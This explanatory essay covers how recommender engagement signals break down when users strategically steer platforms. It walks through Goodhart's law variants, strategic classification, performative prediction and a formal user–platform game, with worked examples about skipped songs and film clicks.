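# How engagement metrics fail when users anticipate being measured

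## Engagement signals and what platforms take them to mean

A recommender is an algorithm that chooses what each user of a platform sees, based on how that user and others have behaved. Recommenders order the feeds on Facebook, TikTok and X, suggest videos on YouTube and queue songs on Spotify. They learn mostly from engagement signals, which are recorded actions that the platform uses to infer what a user wants, such as a click, a like, a skip or the seconds spent on a video. These inferences are usually reasonable. For example, someone who regularly watches cooking videos to the end probably likes them.

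Many users know or suspect that their clicks determine what they are shown next. Some therefore like a post to get more of its kind, or scroll quickly past something interesting to keep similar posts from filling their feed. Such actions are partly reactions to the item and partly attempts to steer the recommender. A platform that treats them only as reactions will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion about the user.

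### The recommendation loop

On a music service, the loop runs like this:

1. The service plays a song that its recommender picked from the catalogue.
2. The listener responds. They play it through, tap the heart, skip after ten seconds, or leave it running while they wash up.
3. The service records the response, together with the song and the listener.
4. The recommender's model, which is a statistical estimate of how this listener responds to songs, changes to fit the new record.
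5. The recommender uses the updated model to pick the next song.

Social media companies run the same loop with more signals. X (2026), in the description that accompanies the code of its For You feed, gives an unusually open account of the choosing step. A model takes in the user's engagement history and estimates, for every candidate post, how likely the user is to perform each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The post's score is a weighted sum:

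score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the estimated probability of action i, and wᵢ is the weight X gives that action. The weights are positive for likes, reposts and shares, and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from crowding the feed, X shows the user the highest-scoring posts. heise online pointed out in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* that X had published the architecture without the weights, so a reader of the code can learn that a block counts against a post, but not by how much.

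TikTok relies more on what people do without thinking about it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, contrast services where new users begin by choosing whom to follow with TikTok, which starts inferring interests from signals such as how long a person watches each video. In its public explanation, TikTok (2023) lists finishing a longer video as a strong indicator of interest and tells users that every new interaction helps the system learn what they like.

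### Why behaviour stands in for value

Platforms use engagement metrics such as watch time as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about. Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, lists companies' underlying goals, such as advertising revenue, satisfied users who come back, and perhaps some civic goals. These goals don't help an algorithm decide which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace the long-run effect of so small a decision. Engagement, however, can be measured for every post within seconds.

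Engagement signals are also far more plentiful than explicit feedback, meaning the ratings, survey answers or stated interests that users give on purpose. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million responses. In 2016, YouTube's researchers cited this difference in volume as their reason for training on completed views instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and surveys.

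Companies sometimes say outright that they take behaviour as a sign of value. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) quote a Google blog post from 2012, the year YouTube switched from optimising clicks to optimising watch time: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". They object more generally that what people click on is not the same as what they like, and that a company that can measure only clicks is apt to forget this.

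A rough proxy can still be useful. According to Narayanan, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. Recommenders do better in the aggregate, where random errors about individuals tend to cancel out. Errors caused by users steering the system are a bigger problem because they may not be random. They can skew the same way across many users and change whenever the algorithm does.

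### The exogeneity assumption

To infer dislike from a skip, a platform has to assume something about what caused the skip. The usual assumption is exogeneity, meaning that a user's response depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) illustrate this in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* with a skipped YouTube video. If exogeneity holds, the user would have skipped the video whichever algorithm had chosen it, so YouTube can treat the skip as a fact about the user's taste and recommend accordingly.

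The assumption that users' responses depend only on the items they see also lets a company reuse its data. Engineers who want to know how users would respond to a new recommender before building it need a counterfactual estimate, which uses data gathered under one algorithm to predict what would happen under another. They can make that estimate from old logs if the assumption holds. But if responses also depend on the algorithm, the logs may not show how users would behave under the new one.

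Engineers have long known that people pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of taste than a click on the sixth. The platform can try to correct for this because it has a record of where it placed each post, but it has no comparable record of what the user believed about the algorithm.

### Naive and strategic users

A listener may enjoy one particular 1980s power ballad without wanting an evening of them. A naive user, who responds to each item only for its immediate value, plays the song to the end. A strategic user also weighs how their response will change later recommendations, and may skip the song despite liking it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives nearly the same example, of a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" for fear of getting too many similar songs.

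Suppose the ballad is worth 3 units of enjoyment now and skipping it is worth nothing. The listener expects that playing it through will bring ten more ballads over the coming week, each worth 1 unit less than whatever would have played instead. Skipping gives up 3 units now but avoids losing 10 later, so the strategic listener skips. If the same listener expected only two extra ballads, skipping would avoid losing only 2, and the listener would play the song to the end. The recorded action changes because the listener's belief about the recommender changes, even though the song and the listener's taste stay the same.

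Anticipation means acting on a belief about how one's behaviour is measured and used, even if that belief is wrong. The service in this example might ignore skips altogether. Cen and colleagues define strategic behaviour by what the user thinks the algorithm does, whether or not the user is right. So a company cannot rule out anticipation by checking that its algorithm gives users no reason for it.

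Users' beliefs about what a platform measures also determine which signal they distort. Cen and colleagues describe a user who likes a cat video but does not want a feed of cats. If this user thinks the platform counts likes and ignores viewing time, they may watch the whole video and withhold the like. If they think viewing time counts, they stop watching early. Platforms supply some of these beliefs. TikTok advises users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", in effect asking them not to act strategically, but on the same page it discloses which actions carry the most weight.

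A company might switch to a signal that users do not think about. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry imagine that Facebook notices people rationing their likes and tracks how fast they scroll instead. That works until users find out and start to manage their scrolling.

### Goodhart's law

Central bankers ran into a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country picked the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, said at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

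Goodhart (2015), in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, recalled the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He granted that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns came in the measures governments had chosen as targets. He also saw in his law the core of a more rigorous argument, the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that when the means of control change, the people being controlled have reason to change their behavior.

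Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's commentary on the auditing of British universities. The two versions are often treated as interchangeable, but the original fits users of a recommender better. A university under audit wants a high score, whereas the listener who skips the ballad has no target for skips and is not trying to score well on anything. The regularity between skipping a song and disliking it breaks down because the service uses it to control what plays next.

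Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Skips, for example, may be excellent evidence of dislike among people who give no thought to the recommender, but much poorer evidence among people who do. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the mechanisms the law covers, so invoking the law does not by itself explain what went wrong in a particular case.

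### Other reasons why engagement misleads

Engagement can mislead even when users do not anticipate being measured, because people have impulses that conflict with the preferences they endorse. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that they later regret watching.

Creators also game the metric. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement either by putting effort into quality or by using easy tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. They prove that once creators adapt, recommending by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending at random.

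Some engagement doesn't come from genuine users. Thomas and Uminsky describe marketplaces where people buy fake reviews and followers to push their content up the rankings. TikTok may decline to recommend videos that seek artificial traffic.

Clickbait creators and sellers of fake followers also act on beliefs about the algorithm, but they try to influence other people's feeds, for reach or money. The strategic listener is trying to improve their own feed, and is the person whose wants the service is trying to infer. The cases also differ on the exogeneity assumption, which fails when users anticipate being measured because their response to an item then depends on the algorithm. An impulsive user, by contrast, may click on the same bait whichever algorithm serves it, and clickbait changes the items on offer without necessarily changing how a given user responds to a given item. In both of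 these cases, the platform can predict the click correctly and be wrong only about its value.

These causes are hard for outside observers to tell apart. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. That is good evidence of a gap between engagement and what people say they want, but impulse or sensational writing could produce such a gap even if users did not anticipate being measured.

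### Three senses of failure

"The metric fails" can mean that users change their behaviour, that the signal becomes a less accurate guide to what they want, or that someone ends up worse off, and none of these guarantees the others.

The listener in the ballad example has changed their behaviour by skipping a song they would otherwise have played. Whether this makes the signal less accurate depends on what the service takes a skip to measure. The skip is misleading if the service treats it as a sign of whether the listener enjoys the song, but accurate if the service treats it as a sign of what they want to hear for the rest of the week. A full play would have misled the service more about the rest of the week. Neither party is obviously worse off, since on the invented numbers the listener gives up 3 units to avoid losing 10, and the service keeps a more contented customer.

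The damage may come later. Suppose the service develops a new recommender that can play one ballad without following it with ten. Its engineers consult the old logs, find that this listener skips ballads, and leave ballads out. The listener misses songs they like, even though they would have had no reason to skip them under the new recommender. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry show in a formal model that strategic users can raise a platform's payoff while the algorithm stays fixed and the users' interests are close enough to the platform's, but that the same behaviour makes the data unreliable for predicting how users would behave under a different algorithm.

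A user who rarely liked songs may start liking every song they enjoy after learning that likes affect recommendations, which probably makes their likes a better signal. A platform may correctly predict every click an impulsive user makes and still fill their evening with things they regret. A listener may also skip a favourite song because they wrongly believe that skips affect recommendations. They miss the song and gain nothing, but the service's records don't distinguish that skip from one that had the intended effect.

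## Formal variants of Goodhart's law and where anticipation fits

A platform that wants to fix a misleading metric needs to know which form of Goodhart's law it faces. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, so the regulator keeps the options that score above some threshold on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. On a video platform, the options might be videos, G the value viewers get from them, and M watch time.

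### Four ways for watch time to mislead

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a platform promotes the videos with the longest watch times. Some have long watch times because they are good, others because viewers left the room with the video running. The top video is probably both good and lucky, so the platform should expect it to be less good than its watch time suggests. This problem affects every inexact metric, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point to Bayesian estimation as a remedy, since it lowers high scores more when the metric is noisier.

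Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy takes values far from those at which anyone checked it. More minutes may well mean more satisfaction among people who watch for up to an hour a day, but at nine hours a day they may be a sign of insomnia. Manheim and Garrabrant call the cause model insufficiency if the platform fitted too simple a curve to its ordinary viewers, and a change in regime if viewing works differently past some point, for instance because autoplay keeps running after the viewer falls asleep. Demski and Garrabrant compare the regressional problem to interpolation and the extremal one to extrapolation.

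Causal Goodhart begins with an action by the regulator. If the platform turns on autoplay, watch time rises because the next video starts by itself, but viewers don't value what they see any more than before. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a builder who uses a model of local wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Enough windmills in one area change the wind, and the model stops working even though it was correct when the builder consulted it.

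Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent "with different goals than the regulator", who may exploit a metric the regulator was going to use anyway. Thomas and Uminsky recount how Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019. The Russian state broadcaster RT was an extreme outlier in how many other channels YouTube recommended it from, although the recommended RT video had only about 55,000 views. Chaslot took this as a sign that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm, but a count of recommendations can't establish what caused them.

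In other cases the regulator's own reward creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A platform that paid creators by the minute watched could expect them to pad their videos.

The variants often occur together. Chaslot also said that YouTube's pursuit of watch time had encouraged conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. His account involves an action by the platform, creators with their own aims and, among the most devoted viewers, probably some extreme watch times.

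### How much harm noise can do

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the noisy case with the equation

M = G + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error in the measure. With this convention, a positive ξ means that watch time overstates a video's value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, once write G = M + ξ, which flips the sign, but they derive their results from M = G + ξ.

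El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that ξ is independent of G. They keep only the options with the highest M and ask whether M and G still rise together within that group. The answer depends on the tails of ξ, that is, on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose the platform keeps only videos with M of at least 4. A worthless video (G = 0) needs an error of at least 4 to get in, and an excellent one (G = 1) needs an error of at least 3. Given that both get in, the video whose error exceeds its minimum by more on average has the higher average score.

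If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), large ones become rare so quickly that the expected overshoot shrinks as the required error grows. The excellent video, which needs a smaller error, therefore overshoots by more and still scores higher on average. If errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected overshoot is the same for every required error, so within the selected group M carries no information about G. Under a power law, where very large errors are much more common, the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the required error. For example, when the density of errors falls as the fifth power of their size, the overshoot averages a third of the required error. The worthless video then scores 4 + 4/3, or about 5.3, on average and the excellent one 4 + 3/3, or 5, so within the selected group a higher score tends to mean a worse video.

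Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all videos. With normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb implies that the correlation stays strong until the platform keeps fewer than about one video in fifty billion. With power-law errors and a goal that has an upper limit, keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. To keep the top 1% safely, the platform would need an overall correlation of 0.99995. However, heavy-tailed errors do little damage if the goal has even heavier tails, because an extreme M then usually comes from an extreme G.

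El-Mhamdi and Hoang speak of a weak Goodhart's law when further selection becomes useless and a strong one when it becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead sort cases by what finally happens to the goal as selection gets stricter:

- Benign: the correlation between M and G fades to zero, but G still climbs to its maximum. Normal errors have this effect.
- Weak: the expected value of G stays below its maximum.
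- Strong: the expected value of G sinks to its minimum.

The two papers therefore label some results differently. When the goal has thin tails and the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the expected value of G first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls back to the average of all videos. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify this as the strong form of Goodhart's law, while Majka and El-Mhamdi classify it as the weak form.

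Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption to get a case that is strong by their own definition. In their example, the options with the lowest value tend to have the largest errors, and hard selection on M drives the expected value of G to zero, the worst possible value. A feed might behave this way if its least valuable videos were also the best at keeping people watching for reasons they regret.

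### Errors that depend on how the measure is used

In all of these results, the distribution of ξ is fixed before selection, so the platform picks from videos that already have their errors. When users anticipate being measured, the error depends on the rule r that they believe to be in force, and one would have to write it as ξ(r). For example, how far the ballad listener's skip misrepresents their enjoyment depends on how they think the service uses skips. A company that has carefully estimated the tails of ξ under its old rule may therefore know little about the errors under a new one. The distortion doesn't require hard selection, since even a service that adjusts its playlists gently can give a listener reason to skip.

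El-Mhamdi and Hoang recognise part of this problem. They observe that a deployed algorithm changes the data it later receives, and they simulate a recommender whose user drifts towards whatever it has already served them. They generated 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how habit-forming the content was. Across the versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the version that did best on the goal scored 56,539. However, although habit biases the simulated user's answers about what they want next, they never answer strategically to steer the algorithm.

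### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. An admissions office could use the number of books as a predictor, but only until parents found out and began buying books to store unread in the attic.

The paper turns this into a game. A player named Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that gives each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A player named Contestant, whose true features are x, can then present different features y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

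f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its features only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to match the correct classification of the original features.

Jury can allow for this response in advance. Suppose a school wants families with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. A family will then buy up to 99 books to get in. If the school requires 200, families that began with 101 or more buy what they need, and those with 100 or fewer don't buy any. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, but a family that already had 150 books has to buy 50 it has no use for.

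Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost function has a simple form like this one. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists. Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on review-spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled the spammers' gaming, and their approach beat a standard classifier even when the modelled gaming was slight.

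Two of the game's assumptions fit recommenders badly. The first, which *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) emphasises, is that Contestant knows the classifier exactly, while people using a feed have to guess. The second is that every Contestant wants to be accepted. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, users maximise perceived utility minus cost, and their perception can be wrong. Users can also want different things. A loan applicant wants a positive prediction, an adversary wants a mistaken one, and someone looking for a film wants a correct one.

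### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes only how deploying a model changes the data, leaving out what individuals want. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) results from people's strategic responses. But the data can change without anyone manipulating anything. For example, drivers who follow a navigation app onto the fastest road can make it slow. For this reason, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that the field merely repackages Goodhart's law.

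Let the loss ℓ(z; θ) be a number for how badly model θ does on a piece of data z. A model θₛ is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself:

θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₛ)

Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if no other model would do better once people had responded to that other model:

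θₒ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

The test for stability compares models on the same fixed data, while the test for optimality evaluates each model on the data that would result from using it.

A music service can get stuck at a stable model. Suppose it wants listeners to finish as many songs as possible. The ballad listener keeps skipping ballads, so the service almost stops playing them, and the listener skips the few it still plays. Retraining on this data gives the service no reason to change. A model that occasionally played a ballad without following it with more might do better if the listener came to trust it, but in the data from the current model, playing ballads looks like a mistake.

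Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and the data don't shift too sharply when the model changes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models also lie close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general stable models can be far from optimal. Optimality is also much harder to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a company can confirm a model is stable from that model's own data, but to confirm it is optimal, the company has to know how people would respond to every alternative.

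Even an optimal model may serve users badly, because it is optimal only for the loss the company chose to minimise. If that loss is the error in predicting clicks, the best model may be one that makes people's clicks easy to predict. The basic framework also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. One needs a repeated game between user and platform to describe a listener who skips a song today because of the ballads they heard last month, or to influence what they hear next month.

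### Is a strategic user an adversary?

Manheim and Garrabrant call a case adversarial when the agent's goals differ from the regulator's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained to score well on a learned proxy for quality, instead calls a case adversarial when the model actively manipulates the proxy. The ballad listener also manipulates the proxy, but they want a good week of music, which is presumably what the service wants to give them.

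*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) notes that in standard strategic classification problems, such as school admissions, only unqualified applicants act against the system. Qualified applicants want the same decision the system is trying to reach.

Levanon and Rosenfeld go further, writing that "not all strategic behavior is gaming" and listing recommendation among the settings where incentives naturally align. By their definition, incentives are aligned if some classifier makes no more errors on strategically altered inputs than the best classifier makes on unaltered ones. They tested this with data on 290 people, who had each rated 40 coats out of 300. Simulated users adjusted their profiles so that the system's predictions would match coats they already knew. This made even a standard classifier more accurate, and a classifier designed for strategic users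 improved on the standard one by up to 6.4%.

That experiment shows that steering can improve a signal, but the conditions were favourable. The users were simulated, and during training the system had access to the private experiences they acted on. Levanon and Rosenfeld acknowledge that learning can fail completely when users respond to their own guesses about a classifier and the system has no information about what those guesses are based on. Real platforms are closer to that situation because they have no record of their users' beliefs.

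Treating every strategic user as an adversary can make a system less accurate. In one of Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary image classifier labelled 93.1% of untampered pictures correctly, while one trained to withstand a worst-case adversary labelled only 79.8% correctly. Feeds differ from image classifiers, but a platform that discounted every deliberate like as an attack would lose information, including likes from people who are trying to show it what they want.

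Anticipation is sometimes adversarial Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, even when the user means no harm. For example, someone who wants to spend less time on a streaming app might close a gripping series after one episode so that the app will stop offering it. That goal conflicts with the company's, because the company earns money from the time users spend there.

The ballad listener's case is closer to the causal variant. As with the windmills, using the measure changes the thing being measured, though here it does so by changing a person's plans. The case also resembles a cobra effect, because the service's response to full plays gives the listener a reason to skip, but the listener's goals don't conflict with the service's.

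The effects of users' false beliefs about the algorithm can resemble regressional or extremal Goodhart. If users hold different mistaken theories, their errors may partly cancel and behave like regressional noise. But if a rumour convinces millions of people that pausing on a post counts as liking it, their behaviour shifts in the same direction at once, much like the change in regime in extremal Goodhart. None of the four variants describes a user whose likes become more informative once they learn that likes shape the feed.

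## A model of one user and one platform over time

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry model users who plan ahead with a repeated game between one user and one platform.

### The rules of the game

Before play begins, the platform announces its algorithm p, which turns an estimate of the user into recommendations. It also announces a finite list Q̂ of user models, the types of user it thinks it might be dealing with. Each model q̂ on the list gives the probability of every possible response to every item. The user studies the announcement and picks a strategy q, a rule that gives the probability of each response B to each item Z. Every round then runs as follows:

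1. The platform uses p to draw an item Z, given its current belief μ (mu), which assigns a probability to each user model.
2. The user responds with B, following q.
3. The user receives a payoff U(Z, B) and the platform a payoff V(Z, B).
4. The platform updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new μ(q̂) = μ(q̂) × q̂(B | Z) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all models)

A model therefore gains weight when it gave the observed response a higher probability than the platform's belief as a whole did.

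The user's real strategy may not match any model on the list. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry use a theorem by the economists Frick, Iijima and Ishii to determine where the platform's belief ends up in that case. They eliminate every model that fits the user's behaviour worse than some rival does, whatever the platform currently believes, and repeat this with the remaining models until they can eliminate no more. They measure fit with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and weight each item by how often the platform shows it. If only one model remains, the platform becomes certain of it, even if it describes the user poorly. If several remain, the theorem shows only that the belief ends up somewhere among them.

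### Two ways to play

A naive user gives each item the response B that maximises U(Z, B), breaking ties at random. This rule does not depend on p or Q̂, so a naive user behaves the same way under every algorithm, as the exogeneity assumption requires.

A strategic user works out, for each strategy q, which user models would survive if they played it. They then choose the q that maximises

min over μ of E[U(Z, B) − λ × d(q, q_naive)]

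where μ ranges over the beliefs that the platform might settle on. The minimum means that the user plans for the worst of these. E stands for the average over the items that p would then recommend and the user's responses to them. The last term is the effort of acting unnaturally: d measures how far q departs from naive behaviour, and λ (lambda) sets how much that bothers the user.

This formula counts only long-run payoffs. In models where people discount future payoffs, a platform could weaken users' motive to steer by waiting before it uses new data. Waiting has no effect in this model because the user considers how the platform uses data but not when, which Cen, Ilyas and Mądry think is closer to how people reason about feeds. The formula also makes steering permanent, since the user picks one strategy and keeps to it.

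### A film service with three types of viewer

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry illustrate the game with a service that offers horror films and comedies. Its list has three user models: a viewer who clicks only on horror, one who clicks only on comedies, and one who clicks on anything. Apart from a small share of random picks, the service recommends films in proportion to its estimate of the chance of a click. It earns 1 for every click. The viewer gains 1 by clicking on a film they like, loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike, and gets nothing from ignoring one.

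Consider a viewer who likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. The service starts with three equally probable user models: horror-only, comedy-only, and both. Each predicts clicks on 80% of films in the genres it includes and none on other films. The viewer clicks on a horror film, which rules out the comedy-only model. If they then ignore two comedies, the probability of the horror-only model rises from 1/2 to 5/6 and then to 25/26. But a single click on a comedy reduces it to zero permanently, because the horror-only model assigns that click zero probability and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

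A naive viewer sooner or later clicks on a comedy they like, and the service concludes that they click on anything. This is a poor description of someone who ignores most comedies, but it is the only model left. The feed becomes half horror and half comedy, and the viewer's average payoff per film is

0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 1/2

A strategic viewer ignores every comedy, including the ones they like. The service settles on the horror-only model and fills 99% of the feed with horror, which gives the viewer a payoff of 0.99 × 4/5, or about 4/5. The service's payoff also rises from 1/2 to about 4/5, because it gets more clicks.

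When few enough picks are random, steering benefits any viewer who has favourites in both of the service's categories, unless they like the same share of each. Steering never hurts the service. A naive viewer clicks only on films they like, so the viewer and the service get the same payoff. A strategic viewer gets at least as much as a naive one, and the service gets at least as much as the strategic viewer, because each click gives the service 1 and the viewer at most 1.

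### Steering as coordination

The three user models are too few to express every preference. A viewer who wants "mostly horror, with an occasional comedy" can't signal that, so they choose the available signal that gets them the best feed. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry describe this as coordination, in which the user anticipates how the platform will interpret their clicks and uses those clicks to steer it toward recommendations that suit both.

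Their general result, Proposition 6.9, gives a condition under which steering raises the platform's payoff, though they concede that it follows almost by definition. Its corollaries are easier to interpret. If the user and platform have identical payoffs, steering can't hurt the platform. The same holds if their payoffs are identical except that the user's has the opposite sign for some items, as with clicks on disliked films. The corollaries don't cover a user who wants to spend less time on the service.

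*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share the same reward, but only the human knows what is valuable. The robot therefore has to learn what the human wants by watching and interacting.

In the simplest example, a human makes two office supplies, and a robot watches and then makes a much larger batch. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that interprets this as a strong preference for staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. If the two values add up to 1, the human does best by making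 one of each whenever a paperclip's value is between 41/92 and 51/92, although someone working alone would do so only at exactly one half.

Like the strategic viewer, the human in this example accepts a small immediate loss to improve what the machine does later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach instead of just doing the task well. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of goals, the robot learned better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert ones, on every measure. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found that humans also teach in the solutions to larger games, and that robots do better for them by interpreting their actions as teaching. Researchers have since scaled such games up much further,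 to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

A commercial platform differs from this robot because it has its own payoff. The film service earns as much from a click the viewer regrets as from one they enjoy. It also takes clicks at face value, which causes problems when the company wants to use them for something else.

### What the logs leave out

The strategic viewer ignores good and bad comedies alike, so the company can't tell from its records which ones the viewer would enjoy. In Proposition 5.4, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry show how this can lead the company to reject a change that would benefit it.

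One example uses a catalogue of four horror films and four comedies, the smallest the proof covers. The viewer likes three of the horror films and two of the comedies. They steer towards horror and click on about 75% of the platform's recommendations. The platform then considers an algorithm that cuts the weight of toxic films to a hundredth. The films it classes as toxic are the three horror films the viewer likes and the two comedies they dislike.

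If the company made 1% of picks random, the viewer would switch to clicking only on comedies. The two comedies they like would take over the feed, and the click rate would rise to nearly 99%. The company estimates from its logs that the rate would instead fall by less than half a percentage point, because it assumes the viewer would keep clicking on horror at the same rate.

The company would get no warning from checking its model against current data, because the model predicts the current click rate correctly. But the predicted loss is very small, and in the proof it shrinks with the share of random picks. A company that cared about toxicity would probably make the change anyway and find the result better than predicted.

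The crude list of user models is also partly to blame. If the same viewer had clicked naively, the service would have settled on the clicks-on-anything model, which predicts the same click rate for every feed, and so would have missed a rise from 62.5% to about 67%. The film example therefore doesn't show that the service could have made a good estimate if the viewer hadn't steered.

### Nearly identical algorithms

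Proposition 6.13 deals with this objection by giving the platform a very flexible set of user models. For each item, the set includes a fine grid of possible response probabilities, so some model comes close to any behaviour the user might choose. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that the estimate can still be badly wrong, even when the new algorithm is as close to the old one as one likes. For some such algorithm and some user, the error is at least

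√(ζ² − 4(β − α))

minus an amount that can be made as small as one likes. Here ζ (zeta) is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs that the platform could predict for itself under the new algorithm, and α and β are lower and upper bounds on the variance of its payoff. If the variance hardly changes with the user's behaviour, the error is about ζ, which is as large as it could be.

The proof constructs a user whose payoff is (V − c)², so they are happiest when the platform's payoff, V, is far above or far below some middle value c. An example is someone who is content to watch videos every evening or hardly ever, but dislikes anything in between. The proof picks c so that the user finds the two options almost equally good. A tiny change in the algorithm then makes the user switch from the heavy use recorded in the company's logs to light use.

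Few real people have such preferences. The variance condition also limits the result, because α and β must bound the variance for every possible strategy. If a platform earns 1 for a click and nothing otherwise, as the film service does, the variance is 0 for a user who always clicks and 1/4 for one who clicks half the time. Then 4(β − α) is 1, while ζ can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error in the platform's estimates, though they may still be wrong.

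Cen, Ilyas and Mądry also sketch a more natural case, though it involves a bigger change to the algorithm. A doctor sometimes orders tests cautiously and sometimes aggressively, for reasons that an AI tool can't observe. If the tool adapts to only one pattern, the doctor keeps two accounts and switches between them, but if a new version can handle both, the doctor uses just one. Data from the two accounts would be a poor basis for predicting how the doctor would use the new version.

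### Better models can backfire

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry show that when users are strategic, a richer set of user models can lower the platform's payoff. Engineers normally expect a richer set to help, or at least to do no harm.

In the film version, Proposition 5.5, a viewer likes half of the horror films and one comedy. With the original three models, they click only on the horror films they like, and the service takes them for a horror fan. The company then adds a fourth model, for viewers who click on both kinds of film but less reliably. In the original models, a fan clicks on almost every film of the right kind, so a viewer who ignores half the horror films fits the new model better. To keep passing as a horror fan, they would have to click on nearly all the horror films, including those they dislike. That isn't worth it to them, so they go back to clicking naively and get a mixed feed.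 With ten films of each kind, the service's click rate falls from about 50% to 30%.

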